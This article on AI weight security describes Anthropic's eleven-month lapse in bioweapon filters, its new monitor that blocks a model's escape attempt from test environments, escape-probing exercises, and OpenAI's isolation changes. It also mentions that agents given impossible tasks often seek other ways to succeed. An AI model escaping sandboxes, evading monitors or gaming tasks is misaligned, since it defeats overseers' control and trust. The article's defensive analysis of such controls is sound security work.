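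Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. The Risk Report also describes an April incident involving contractors' access, in which no model weights were taken. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both, but anyone relying on its policy documents during those eleven months would have believed the filters were running.

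### What the two companies changed

Anthropic paused hacking evaluations of its unreleased models by outside parties and briefly stopped its own. It concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and added several more. A monitor now blocks a model's escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and had its unreleased models look for ways to escape.

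Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. They should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, rather than on a fixed schedule. They should also let the model examine the environment's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally with a second sealed environment around the first. They should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to succeed.

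Developers could test a weight store in much the same way. Before engineers connect a new cluster to the weights, a model or a person could read the network settings and then try to send out a dummy file, using a copy of the cluster that holds no weights. Anthropic doesn't report doing this, but it does report related work that began in April, before the incidents came to light. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work.

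Those exit criteria could have served as tests, but Anthropic hasn't published them. It says that most teams had met theirs by early summer. It doesn't say how many accounts lost access or whether a red team later tried to get round the new limits, though the results of such an attempt would be useful evidence of how well the limits work.

OpenAI's published changes focus on isolation. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using the internet in research clusters, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. It now requires stronger isolation wherever model-written code runs. This reduces one risk to weights, because research clusters often hold copies of them and model-written code could send those copies out.

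By early September, METR had published an independent review of the OpenAI incident, while Anthropic was still planning one with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index. In July 2025, its panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+. The same year, the French organisation SaferAI scored companies' risk management based on their published frameworks, and put Anthropic first with 35 per cent.

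Both ratings reward companies for publishing good policies, and neither involves testing a company's network. Encouraging publication is reasonable, but it is a poor way to measure weight security. A developer that runs a large red-team exercise every quarter and publishes nothing would score lower than one that describes an excellent programme it has never carried out. The index also had no separate grade for security in 2025, so a company could improve its overall grade without changing how it protects its weights.

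Commercial ratings firms such as SecurityScorecard and Bitsight scan a company's public addresses for outdated software and unsafe settings, and search for leaked passwords. Because they need no permission, they can compare all developers in the same way and repeat the check daily. Such a scan would probably have detected DeepSeek's open database. Like other scans, it misses internal accounts with too much access, and a large cloud company may score badly because of thousands of machines unrelated to model weights.

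METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report in more depth, using non-public material that Anthropic provided. The section argued that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research. METR found significant problems with the reasoning and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Because METR had this access and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its review is more credible than a grade based on documents. The section does not concern weight security, but a reviewer with security expertise could examine a red-team report in the same way.

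### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside reviewers normally get. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such evaluators, including who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. The roadmap, updated on 19 October, gives no start date for the evaluators and doesn't specify whether they will examine weight security. Anthropic's account of its commitments mentions independence, but this is difficult to assess before anyone knows who will pay the evaluators.

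An embedded evaluator could check things that no published report shows. If a company postponed its red-team exercise because of a product launch, the evaluator could learn of it that week, while readers of a Risk Report might wait six months. The evaluator could also watch an exercise, compare the testers' signed report with the version that reaches the board, and choose which repairs to retest. An account that can read test records but can't open the weight files would be enough for this work, and would avoid creating another insider whom attackers might bribe to steal the weights.

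A specialist in evaluating models' abilities who fills the role may not notice that a penetration test left out the backup site. A small team would need at least one member who has run such tests, and permission to publish the dates and scope of tests without the company's approval.

### Developers that publish their weights

A company that intends to release a model's weights has less reason to fear theft, but it still has to protect them until the release because final testing may show that the model is too dangerous to publish. Meta's 2025 framework provides for this case by keeping high-risk models unreleased and limiting access to a core team. The protection has to be in place before the test results arrive. If training ends in March and testing reveals the danger in June, someone could already have copied the weights in between.

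Partners can be the weakest point before a model's release, because cloud companies and early customers often already have the weights. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer leaked one of the company's models in January 2024. The developer's tests should therefore cover the partners' copies, or the contract should require partners to show that they test them.

Releasing weights can also expose an access key, private training data or a more capable checkpoint that the company meant to keep, if one is left in the upload. Publication, like theft, cannot be reversed. To catch such mistakes before release, someone who did not prepare the upload can download it from a private page to a clean machine, list every file and compare each one's hash with the approved version. The check takes about an hour and has to be repeated after every change to the files, including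 a small correction on the day of release.

After a developer publishes its weights, the main risk changes from copying to tampering. An attacker who takes over the developer's account on a model-sharing site could replace the weights with an altered version, and files in some formats can run hidden code when a user loads them. The developer can test its defences by trying to get a harmless altered file through its own release process. It should also publish the hashes of the original files somewhere that the same account can't change, and check the public files against them every day.

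Most developers that publish weights also keep some models closed, such as larger versions they use to train the public ones. These closed models are still worth stealing, and releasing a smaller version makes the stolen weights easier to use because it reveals much of the architecture that a thief would otherwise have to work out.
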